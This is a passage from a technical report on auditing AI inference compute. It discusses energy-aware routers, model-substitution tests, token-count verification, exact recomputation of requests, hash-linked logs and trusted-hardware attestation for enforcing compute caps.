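A router can take energy use into account when it chooses a model. To test how well this works, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, ran nine open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on about 3,000 questions from seven standard tests. For each answer, they recorded whether it was correct, how long it took and how much energy the GPU used above its idle level. They measured the energy by reading the GPU's power sensor five times a second.

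They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose which of the nine should answer. It first learned to imitate the choice of the cheapest model that had answered correctly. In a second stage, it made its own choices and received a reward:

reward = 2 − λ × energy rank if the answer was correct, or −1 if it was wrong

The energy rank runs from 0 for the model that used the least energy on that question to 1 for the one that used the most, and λ was 0.4 in the main version. The formula doesn't account for the size of the differences in energy use. In the paper's example, four models use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 joules. The reward falls by the same amount between 85 and 95 joules as between 280 and 3,800, so it gives the router little extra incentive to avoid the 3,800-joule model.

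On 913 questions not used in training, the main version of the new router got 60.9% right, using an average of 1,692 joules per answer. UniRoute, an existing router, got 61.8% right at 2,192 joules, so the new router used 23% less energy for similar accuracy. But always using a single 7-billion-parameter model beat both routers, with 64.0% right at 282 joules.

Siddiqui and colleagues respond that this model got only 26.2% on one of the seven tests, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Their router scored 52.4% on it, which supports their point, but UniRoute scored 19.3%. The best evidence for routing in their results comes from a simpler method that compares each question with similar ones from the training set. It got 79.0% right at 3,698 joules, while the most accurate single model got 79.1% right at 4,128 joules.

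Siddiqui and colleagues calculated the comparison between routers from stored results, which included the measured energy of each answer. They looked up the result for whichever model a router chose, without running the router and model together, so the comparison leaves out the energy for loading models and the effects of batching many users' requests.

The main comparison also leaves out the energy used to make the routing decision. The trained router took about 0.8 seconds per decision in each of two sessions, but used about 30 joules per decision in one and a few hundred in the other. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the difference to how busy the chip was. Subtracting the lower figure leaves nearly all of the router's 500-joule advantage over UniRoute, but subtracting the higher one could remove most of it. For an auditor, the time a router occupies a chip may be a steadier measure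 than the energy it uses.

Small changes in the router's training also greatly changed which models it chose. With different training settings, it sent every question to the same 8-billion-parameter model and answered 57.3% correctly, using 297 joules per answer. The main version spread the questions over eight models and used 5.7 times as much energy per answer. The two versions differed in accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which users might hardly notice. An audit therefore needs to record when the operator updates its router, even if the models stay the same.

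*ADAPT* (Srun, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) measured energy use only for the routing decision, using the monitoring program CodeCarbon on a machine with two A100s. The router compares a query with short descriptions of specialist services and sends it to a general service if no specialist stands out. With 14 specialists, a small text-matching model used about 1.5 milliwatt-hours per query and chose correctly 72% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter language model used 5 milliwatt-hours and chose correctly 55% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter one used 16 milliwatt-hours and chose correctly 80% of the time.

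These figures are 0.6%, 2% and 7% of Google's 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt. The comparison is rough because Google's figure includes idle machines and cooling. An auditor could often ignore a small router, but not a large one serving mostly short, low-energy queries.

Srun and colleagues also found that adding services can change where existing queries go. They tested a fixed threshold for how clearly a specialist had to stand out to receive a query. One router correctly sent 94% of unrelated queries to the general service when there were three specialists, but only 32% when there were 14. Their solution is a threshold that rises with the number of services. An operator that kept a fixed threshold while adding larger specialist models could increase its computation without receiving more queries.

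*The Compression Paradox* inferred energy use because the author had no access to the providers' hardware. The experiment shortened prompts from five sets of coding, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and sent them to commercial models. The released comparison covers 16,270 calls to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. Relative to the full prompts, the estimated energy changed as follows:

| Share of the prompt kept | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o-mini |
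|---|---|---|
| 70% | +257% | +2.4% |
| 50% | +753% | −26% |
| 30% | +2,140% | +22% |

DeepSeek-Chat's average answer grew from 21 tokens with the full prompt to 798 with the shortest one, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed between 20 and 39. The share of correct answers fell from 26% to 1.5% or less, so hardly anyone would shorten prompts this way. But the experiment shows that a gateway that shortens a prompt can greatly increase the total number of tokens, depending on which provider receives it.

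The energy figures themselves are much weaker evidence than the token counts. They come from an estimate based on tokens and assumed model size, which in its simplified form is:

energy in joules ≈ 0.15 × (input tokens + 4 × output tokens) × √(parameters in billions) × PUE

In the paper's comparison with measurements of two open models, such estimates had an average error of about 35%. The absolute values in the paper cannot come from this formula. With a PUE of 1.2, the formula gives about 14 joules for 20 output tokens from a model with only one billion parameters, but the paper gives 0.0066 joules per call for GPT-4o-mini. An auditor should therefore use only the relative changes.

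Even some of the relative figures depend heavily on assumptions. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-Chat used 17 times as much energy as GPT-4o-mini on full prompts. Since both models received the same prompts and generated about 20 tokens each, nearly all of that gap must come from the assumed model sizes and provider adjustments. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini.

### Splitting work among providers

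A gateway that looks for the lowest price may routinely spread one customer's work over many providers. A customer can do the same deliberately to evade a limit. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP per quarter, a customer could buy 1.5 × 10^23 from each of ten providers. It would exceed the limit by half, yet each provider would see only 15% of the permitted amount. Ansari warns that many small deployments in different places could similarly add up to as much compute as one large deployment without any of them attracting attention.

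*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes a platform through which cloud providers would share information about their customers. It takes the idea from the financial sector, where banks exchange warning signs of fraud that none could recognise alone. The paper rates audits of customers' compute as moderately effective and relatively invasive. It suggests limiting the intrusion by auditing only customers who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours per quarter, in places with a high risk of prohibited use.

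A threshold applied separately by each provider would miss the customers that the platform is supposed to find unless it were low enough. A customer who exceeds a limit L by using n providers must buy more than L/n from at least one of them. To catch customers who split their work among up to ten providers, the threshold in the example would have to be 10^23 FLOP or lower. Lowering it would also catch more customers who buy from only one provider and are far below the limit.

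When a customer crossed the lower threshold at one provider, that provider could notify the regulator, which would then ask the other providers for the same customer's totals. The platform would therefore not have to collect every customer's purchases. Providers would need to report only the customer's chip-hours or FLOP for the quarter, not prompts or individual usage records, and they would not learn who buys from their rivals.

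Even so, the regulator would need to know that ten accounts belong to the same customer. For companies, this means collecting information about owners and subsidiaries. For individuals, it could mean linking a person's accounts at several AI services, which would reveal which services they use and how much, even without the text of their queries. Such links would be easier to justify for companies that buy computing on an industrial scale than for ordinary users, and a high limit would exclude most ordinary users.

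Gateways need a separate reporting rule, because otherwise a provider would report a gateway as one very large customer and the gateway would report the same computing again under its customers' names. Providers could name the gateway and leave it to report who made the requests. The gateway's combined ledger would help with this, since it may already show how much one customer bought from many providers. But the platform would not cover chips that customers own. Ansari points out that a model running on someone's own machine, outside any network, has no shared monitoring.

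### A record that survives routing

Software engineers already follow requests through large systems by giving each one an identifier that every program passes on. An audit could extend this practice across companies. Chen and colleagues list proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, for routing AI requests and for using several providers through one interface. Such standards would be a natural place for the necessary fields:

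- a trace identifier, created by the first company to receive the request and copied by all the others
- an identifier for each call, with the identifier of the parent call that caused it
- the exact model version and number format
- the class of chip, with two entries if prefill and decoding run on different types
- the region where the chips are, separate from the region that accepted the request
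- the outcome, such as delivered, discarded, failed or answered from a stored response
- the party responsible for the count, and the party whose limit it uses up

The party that ran the model should be responsible for the count, because it knows what its chips processed. A gateway can keep its own token count for billing, but the auditor would not add it to the total.

Suppose a user sends a 1,000-token prompt. A router with 1.5 billion parameters chooses an 8-billion-parameter model, whose answer the operator discards. The operator then sends the prompt through a gateway to a 70-billion-parameter model. The first provider fails after 200 output tokens, and a second one completes the answer. The records would look like this:

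| Call | Parent | Event | Responsible for the count | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Request arrives | Nobody | None | None |
| 2 | 1 | Router chooses a model | Operator | 1,005 | 3.0 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 1 | Small model answers, discarded | Operator | 1,500 | 2.4 × 10^13 |
| 4 | 1 | Gateway forwards the request | Nobody | None | None |
| 5 | 4 | Large model fails | Provider A | 1,200 | 1.68 × 10^14 |
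| 6 | 4 | Large model answers, delivered | Provider B | 1,500 | 2.1 × 10^14 |

The total is 4.05 × 10^14 FLOP, of which the answer the user received accounts for only 52%. If the auditor also added the gateway's count for the delivered answer, the total would rise to 6.15 × 10^14 FLOP. All four counts would use up the operator's limit, although outside providers supplied two of them.

The structure also helps the auditor find missing records. If provider A reports call 5 but nobody reports call 4, the auditor knows that a gateway or operator has left out a record. If the gateway lists call 5 as a child and provider A has no record of it, the auditor can ask provider A why. A provider that receives a call without a trace identifier should start a new trace, so the total still includes the computation even if nobody yet knows who caused it. Each company could sign its own entry to make later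 changes detectable.

Providers may object that exact chip types and model versions are trade secrets. They could show these fields only to the auditor and give customers a code instead. Trace identifiers carry a privacy risk because companies could use them to combine what they know about a person. A random identifier for each request would limit this risk, provided only the first company to handle the request can connect it to an account.

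Companies would also have to keep the records long enough for an audit. According to Ansari, Google's standard retention period for abuse monitoring was 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models, and customers had to turn on its data access logs separately. For an annual audit, companies would need to keep the fields above for at least a year, but not the text of the requests.

Records that link calls are most useful when different companies hold them, because an operator that runs the router and every model on its own chips can omit the whole trace.

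## Testing whether the reported tokens and model are true

Even a complete set of linked records may give the wrong model or the wrong token count. The tests an auditor can run on the entries depend on the access the operator grants. With no special access, the auditor can only send queries to the service. With access to the model, the auditor can recount tokens, and with stored inputs and details of each run, repeat past requests.

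Researchers designed most published tests to catch overcharging, and only some can also detect understated compute. None can detect a request that the operator left out of the log.

| Test | Access needed | Finds understated compute? | Works with a router? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | Queries and a trusted reference | Yes, if a larger model answered than the records name | Only if each answer carries its model's name |
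| Padded answers | Queries | No | Doubtful |
| Token recount | The model's next-token probabilities | Not as published, but an auditor could reverse it | Yes, if each answer carries its model's name |
| Predicted reasoning length | Examples of the model's reasoning | Only if the gap is large | Needs a predictor for each model |
| Recomputation | Stored inputs, weights and run details | Yes, in the records checked | Yes |

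### Which model answered

If the records name an 8-billion-parameter model but a 70-billion-parameter model produced the output, they understate the computation by a factor of almost nine. Customers usually worry about the opposite, paying for the large model and getting the small one, but the same tests can check for both.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard for an outside auditor, who can't see the weights or the servers. A dishonest provider may serve a compressed version of the right model, mix in answers from another model, or behave differently when it recognises a test.

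*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one query per prompt, and the prompts can look like ordinary traffic. The auditor sends a prompt to the service and runs the same prompt many times, say 50, on a local copy of the model. Each answer gets a score based on how far down the model's list of likely next tokens its tokens ranked. If 40 of the 50 local answers score lower than the service's answer, that answer is at the 80th percentile. When the service runs the same model, the percentiles from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 100. The auditor rejects the claim that the service runs the model if a spread this uneven would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

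For the same number of queries, this test detected substitutions more reliably than the two tests Zhu and colleagues compared it with. The substitutes included a 4-bit version of the right model, a model with hidden instructions, fine-tuned versions, and different models. But the auditor has to use the same settings as the service and needs the model's weights, so the test only works on open models unless the operator hands over the weights.

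A failed test also doesn't show that the compute figure is wrong. A 4-bit version of a model performs about the same number of operations per token as the original, although it may need less chip time. *API-TAIL* (2026) raises a related objection, that comparing a service with a single reference setup confuses substitution with legitimate choices. Providers choose the temperature (how randomly each token is picked), penalties for repetition, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* treats all of these as honest service and looks for answers that the named model would be unlikely to produce, which also requires the model's weights.

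A service that routes requests among several models would fail the test by Zhu and colleagues even if its operator were honest, because they count any mixture of models as a deviation. If an operator sells a service as "automatic", there is no single model to compare it with. The auditor would need the name of the model behind each answer and would have to test the answers attributed to each model separately.

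Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate what share of the answers came from another model. Their method, IRIS, asks a service for random digits, coin flips or short random strings. Language models are bad at randomness, each in its own way, and a program can learn their habits from labelled samples. The samples give two rates: how often the named model gives an answer that looks untypical of it (a), and how often the substitute does (q). If a fraction f of the service's answers look untypical, then:

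share from the substitute = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose a is 2%, q is 60% and f is 19.4%. The substitute then gave 30% of the answers. If the records list a million requests of 1,500 tokens each, all under the 8-billion-parameter model, the total is 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. If 30% of those requests went to the 70-billion-parameter model, the true total is 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The auditor can therefore correct the reported total instead of just rejecting it.

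For pairs of models different enough to tell apart, IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged honest service 1.7% of the time. When it had samples from the substitute, it estimated the share to within four percentage points. Without those samples, q is unknown and the method gives only a lower bound on the share, about 18% in the example.

A compute auditor should be careful with that estimate when a router is involved. A router that chooses models by request content would probably send a request for one random digit to the smallest model, so each model's share of such requests may be quite different from its share of ordinary ones. The auditor also needs a trusted reference for the named model. The developer's own service can be the reference when a gateway is under audit, but it isn't independent when the developer is the operator under audit.

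IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their number formats and low-level software differed. An auditor who treated every such flag as proof of a false record would accuse many honest providers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin exclude changes in reasoning effort because these bring no extra profit to a gateway that bills by the token, but such changes can greatly affect the amount of computation.

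Some services appear to misname their models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell access. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google and about 37% through the three resellers.

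These figures are weak evidence about ordinary providers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues don't extend them even to the other 14 resellers, and they caution that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity without proving it. They also note that a service that passes the test may later change models. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the test at unannounced times throughout the period the declaration covers. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper appeared, so an annual audit might come too late to get their records.

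According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many audits assume access that hosted services do not give. Outsiders typically see a fixed interface and have to check answers afterwards, without control over prompts, sampling or logs. The paper therefore tries to identify the model using only the reasoning summaries that a service displays. A regulator could, and probably should, demand better access.

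### Padded answers

A provider paid by the token can also raise the customer's bill by making the model produce longer answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of doing this on four open models. Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average.

One test checks whether a provider has been lengthening its answers. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request for more detail. The first push towards longer answers adds much more text than a further push, so if the request hardly lengthens the answers, the provider has probably lengthened them already. The average detection rate was 85.1%, with less than 2% false alarms, and the test flagged 7 of 15 commercial services.

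For a compute audit, however, a record that counts the tokens in a padded answer is correct, because the model did generate them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider counts tokens accurately. The test can't detect understated compute, and an operator close to its cap has a reason to shorten answers rather than pad them. A router could also distort the comparison by sending the two versions of a question to different models.

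### Recounting tokens with the model

An auditor who can see an answer can't always tell how many tokens it took, because different sequences of tokens can produce the same text. A model may produce "Morocco" as one token or as several. Only the provider sees which, so it could overcharge by reporting the longer version.

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the auditor access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. For every answer, the auditor calculates the evidence of misreporting:

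E = reported number of tokens − average number the model would use for the same text

To estimate the average, the auditor has the model reproduce the same text several times, blocking any token that would spell something else. Blocking tokens distorts how often each way of splitting the text into tokens appears, so the auditor weights each sample by its probability under the unrestricted model divided by its probability under the restricted one. A further correction, based on drawing a random number of samples, makes the estimate right on average.

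The auditor then combines the evidence in a running score M, which starts at 1:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × E)

λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the expected score stays at 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of rising above 20, however long the auditor continues. If the provider adds two tokens to each answer and λ is 0.05, the score grows by about 10% per answer and passes 20 after 32 answers.

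In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test detected misreporting providers within about 70 answers and kept false accusations below 5%. Velasco and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the test will eventually detect any provider that overreports on average.

As published, the test misses underreporting. If the provider leaves out two tokens per answer, the score shrinks by 10% each time and never reaches 20. An auditor could change the plus sign to a minus, with λ small enough to keep every factor positive, and the same reasoning would apply to missing tokens. But a provider has little to gain from underreporting this way, because it can't report fewer tokens than the shortest tokenization of the text, and models usually produce close to that number already. It could hide far more computation in text that the auditor never sees.

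The test still works with a router if the record shows which model produced each answer. The auditor calculates E with that model's probabilities and continues with the same score, because an honest provider's evidence averages zero whichever model answered. If the auditor used the wrong model, the probabilities and even the set of possible tokens would differ, and an honest provider could fail.

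The main obstacle to using the test on closed models is the access it requires. Velasco and colleagues point to Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk AI system once other ways of checking it have proved insufficient. A cap on inference would need a broader rule, because the cap would also cover systems that are not high-risk and because next-token probabilities depend on the weights as well as the code.

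### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many providers charge for reasoning tokens but show the user only a summary of them or nothing, partly because competitors could use the full text to copy the model. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The record lists 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 are reasoning tokens, so the user saw the text of only 326.

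In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI models of that period and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. At 25 to one, the earlier example of 1,000 input and 500 output tokens would also involve 12,500 hidden reasoning tokens. On a dense 70-billion-parameter model, these would raise the computation from 2.1 × 10^14 to 1.96 × 10^15 FLOP, so an operator that declared only the visible tokens would leave out 89% of it.

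Outsiders can try to predict the number of hidden reasoning tokens, since harder problems usually take more reasoning. Sun and colleagues first tried small neural networks on four sets of reasoning by DeepSeek's R1. On every set, the networks predicted the right range of lengths, or a count within 25% of the true one, less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues trained language models to predict the token count. Their system, PALACE, reads the question and the answer, classifies the subject as mathematics, programming, medicine or general, and applies a version tuned to that subject. In one setting, 63.8% of its predictions fell within 33% of the true count, while none of the simpler methods reached 50%. Building the system requires the provider to release examples with the full reasoning and guarantee that its own model produced them.

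PALACE looks for inflated counts, but an auditor could equally flag counts that are too low. The auditor would still miss small understatements. If the true count is 12,500 tokens and the operator reports 9,000, the report is 28% too low. An auditor who allows for errors of 33% would accept it even if the prediction were perfect, and the declared computation for that request would be 25% too low. A total over many requests may be more reliable than any single estimate, unless the predictions share a bias, which the auditor can't measure without knowing some true counts.

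Routers make prediction harder, because the length of reasoning on the same question may vary greatly between models and between effort settings of the same model. The auditor would need to know which model and setting were used for each request, and would need a predictor trained for that combination.

According to *Token Inflation*, audits of token counts, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Velasco and colleagues, can fail when the audited provider controls the evidence.

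### Why a rerun gives different numbers

An auditor can check a record most directly by rerunning the request. The operator keeps the input, the output and the details of the run. The auditor later selects some records and runs the named model on the same input using a trusted machine. If the results match, the named model could have produced the output, and the auditor can count the output's tokens, including any stored reasoning.

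The difficulty is that chips round their results, so the outcome of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The differences are small, but one of them can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and from then on the two answers diverge.

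Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that accepting results that match only approximately allows a dishonest operator to hide other work, such as unreported requests added to a batch.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that most of the apparent randomness has a definite cause. Repeated runs of the same batch gave results identical to the last bit, even across different physical cards and cloud companies, when the chip type, software, number format and division of the model among chips were the same. The only real randomness came from "atomic" additions, in which a chip adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. In these experiments, atomic additions occurred only in some programs that convert compressed integer weights back for calculation.

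Baker and colleagues had instead suggested running the whole model in integer arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Cankaya's finding is consistent with this, because the programs that caused trouble store their weights as integers but still add in floating point. But an operator would have to change how it runs its models to use integer arithmetic throughout, whereas Cankaya's method requires no change to the serving software.

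### What exact recomputation requires

For each request, the operator has to record:

- the type of chip, which determines how it rounds
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how it divided the model among chips, separately for prefill and decoding
- the versions of the software, and any custom code
- the batch size at each pass through the model

The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the batch size adds one number per pass. If a pass mixes prefill and decoding, as often happens with continuous batching, the operator also has to record each request's phase and length. The list covers only the arithmetic. To check how the model picked each token, the auditor also needs the temperature and, as Baker and colleagues point out, the random seed.

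The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. To imitate the exponential function, Cankaya fed a chip every possible 32-bit input and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table. Cankaya tested the program on Qwen3 4B, a model with 36 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. For the feed-forward block, the program reproduced every intermediate value computed by four types of chip, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention block, all 71 million values matched on a text of 4,000 tokens.

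The program has so far reproduced only a small dense model. Cankaya also ran real mixture-of-experts models twice on the same hardware, and all but one, which had the integer problem, gave repeatable results. An auditor with matching chips could therefore already check those models. Cankaya expects the emulation to extend to mixture-of-experts models because their extra steps use the same operations, but has not yet shown this. The work covers only Nvidia chips, and on the H100 and related chips, the program does not yet imitate the proprietary routines that sometimes process texts shorter than about 250 tokens.

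Rounding in the results may reveal requests that an operator did not report, for example if it reports a batch of eight but ran sixteen. This check has gaps, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results. In prefill, batch size did not affect the results for texts above about 4,000 tokens. Some operators also use software that gives the same result for any batch size, as DeepSeek does for its V4 models. Cankaya suggests that a rule could require software whose results depend on whatever the auditor wants to check.

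Recomputation can reveal that the model used was larger or smaller than the one the record names, or that the stored reasoning is longer than the declared count. It also suits routed services, because each record names its own model and the auditor reruns that one. If the router is a model, the auditor can rerun it too, to check whether it makes the same choice. If the choice also depended on how busy the servers were, the record has to include that information.

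### How many records to check

An auditor can't repeat every request, but a random sample is usually enough to find widespread misreporting. The earlier formula for finding missing customers also works for false records. With 1% of the records false, 300 random checks find at least one with a probability of about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks do as well for a billion records as for a million. To keep the probability at 95%, the auditor needs about three divided by the share of false records:

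| Share of false records | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

These numbers are correct only if a check always detects a false record. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many checks. A statistical test that wrongly flags 5% of honest records would also produce about 15 false alarms in 300 checks of an honest operator, whereas exact recomputation gives a match or a mismatch.

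An auditor who finds one false record also can't infer from it how many records are false. If 3 of 300 sampled records are false, the best estimate of the false share is 1%, but the true share could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%.

More seriously, falsifying a small share of the records can hide a larger share of the computation. In the earlier example of a routed service, models with 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters answered a million queries and used 1.29 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose the operator relabels 10,000 answers from the largest model as answers from the smallest. This falsifies 1% of the records but hides 1.18 × 10^19 FLOP, or 9% of the total.

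An auditor who checked the records with the largest declared FLOP first, as auditors do with the largest invoices, would rarely check the relabelled records, because they look small. Simple random selection avoids this problem. An auditor with separate measurements of chip time or energy could select by those instead, and would find the relabelled requests more easily.

Repeating ordinary requests takes a modest amount of computation. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Repeating them takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to run a day of traffic from the gateway OpenRouter on a model of that size. Three modern server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, or about 30 if imitating the GPU's rounding takes ten times as much computation.

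For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya gives about 275 processors before that allowance. At the 60% utilisation assumed for the smaller figure, the number would be about 460, and the allowance would raise it to several thousand, so an auditor of long agent sessions would probably want to use real GPUs.

### Keeping the prompts

Recomputing a request requires its text, which raises the privacy problem that usage records avoid. Storing the text adds little cost. A million requests of 1,500 tokens take up about six gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing it. The intermediate values also need little space, since a hash of one of them from late in the calculation is enough for comparison.

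The text may contain medical details, trade secrets or state secrets, so Baker and colleagues list several ways to limit its exposure. The operator could delete the text after a few days if no discrepancy turned up, or keep it encrypted in the customer's own country. Large customers could store their own prompts and hand them over on request. Small customers could confirm their use, although Baker and colleagues concede that these customers might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than claimed had answered them.

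The auditor could also choose the sample without seeing any text. The operator sends a hash of each stored request, the auditor picks some of the hashes, and the operator keeps only those requests and deletes the rest. Sampling ten requests a day would give about 300 in a month. The operator has to finalize each record before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could record those accurately and falsify the others.

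The sample would leave out customers who have opted out of data retention. If they account for 20% of the traffic, even a perfect result from the sample covers only the other 80%. Without a further rule, the operator could put anything it wanted to hide in that category. The rule could require these customers to keep the text themselves, or it could let the auditor's machine check a few of their requests while they are running.

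## Protecting records from alteration

Cryptography can stop an operator from rewriting its records after learning which ones the auditor has picked, and some methods can also show which program or model produced an answer.

### Hash-linked logs

The cheapest protection is a log that makes later changes detectable. For each of the million usage records in the earlier example, the operator writes the record in a fixed format and calculates a 32-byte hash of it. The format must be fixed because even an extra space would change the hash. The operator then hashes the record's hash together with the previous entry's hash and signs the combined hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the operator later changes a record's token count from 1,500 to 150, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of later entries.

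The operator holds the signing key, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To rule this out, it has to give an outsider a fingerprint of the log soon after writing the entries. The usual fingerprint is a Merkle root. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left.

Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor who already has the root wants to check entry 3. The operator sends entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn. If the final hash equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the operator sent the root. For a log with a million entries, the auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and sees none of the other entries.

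An outsider can still work out a short or predictable entry from its hash by hashing likely guesses and comparing the results. The operator can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

This check shows that an entry has not changed since the operator sent the root, but the token count in it may have been false from the start. If the operator numbers its entries, a gap in the numbers will reveal a later deletion, but not a request it never logged. Signing an energy reading also does not correct sensor error, so if a sensor reads 5% low, the signed figure will be 5% too low.

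### The IETF draft

*Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common format for such logs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The format is meant for AI agents that pass work to one another, where an agent might claim to use a capable, well-tested model but run a cheaper one.

Each entry gives the type of proof, the agent that ran the model, the model's name, a hash of its weights and architecture, and a hash of the output. It also has a timestamp, a signature and a reference to a separate log of outputs. A registry stores the entries, and the agents' requests carry only the Merkle root, inside an OAuth token, which one program uses to prove to another that it has permission. Every program that receives the token therefore gets a copy of the root, which makes it harder to rewrite the log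 unnoticed.

A compute auditor could not use the format as it stands, because it has no fields for token counts, chip time or energy. It records when the agent generated the proof, which may be hours after the request. Krishnan and colleagues also recommend checking these entries only for high-risk actions such as financial decisions, but every request counts toward a compute cap. Adding the fields of the routed record described earlier would be simple, since the signature covers whatever the entry contains.

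One of the draft's sample policies could help detect missing records by requiring every model output in the separate log to have a matching inference entry. However, an operator that writes both logs can leave a request out of both.

The document is a first version dated 18 March 2026. Its intended status is "informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it. It was due to expire on 19 September 2026 unless its authors renewed it. In spring 2026, the IETF working group's page, *Secure Patterns for Internet CrEdentials (spice)*, listed it as a related draft, not one the group had adopted. In *AFiR SPICE Profile*, another individual draft, Rotzin (2026) claims to describe the first system to use the format in production.

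### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system, should not be able to read or change. When a program starts in a TEE, the hardware computes a hash of the program and its configuration, called the measurement. After the program answers a request, the hardware signs a short statement, called a quote, that contains the measurement, the firmware version and some data from the program, which in Krishnan and colleagues' format is a hash of the input and output. The chip signs with its own key, which its manufacturer has certified.

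The auditor checks that the certificate traces back to the manufacturer, that the manufacturer has not revoked it, and that the signature is valid. The auditor also checks that the measurement matches a program they have examined and that the hash matches the request in the record. If every check passes, the auditor knows which program handled the request and on what kind of chip.

The auditor also learns which model ran and how many tokens it processed only if the program hashes the weights it loads, counts the tokens and includes both results in the data that the hardware signs. The draft does not require this. The agent signs the model's hash, but the hardware does not, so the quote identifies the model only if the measurement also covers the weights. The draft also lets operators reuse a quote for a while to save time, but an old quote cannot contain the hash of a new request.

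The program could add a power reading and a clock time to the signed data. If these come from a meter or clock outside the protected area, the operator could feed in a false value before the hardware signs it. A reading from the chip's own sensor would be harder to falsify, but Yang and colleagues found that on an A100 or H100 such readings reflect only 25% of the runtime.

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to build the chip correctly, guard its certification keys, and find and announce flaws. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to extract secrets from the hardware or force it into errors, but they place such attacks outside the usual threat model because they require physical access. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers, but not for a compute audit, because the operator often owns the chips and controls the building.

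Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could resist tampering by its owner. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which has access to all data going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

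Existing TEEs at least add little overhead. Krishnan and colleagues put the added delay at milliseconds, even for models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the size of a quote at two to four kilobytes. At the larger size, quotes for a million requests would take up about four gigabytes. Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet support work spread over several chips, which large models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

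### Zero-knowledge proofs

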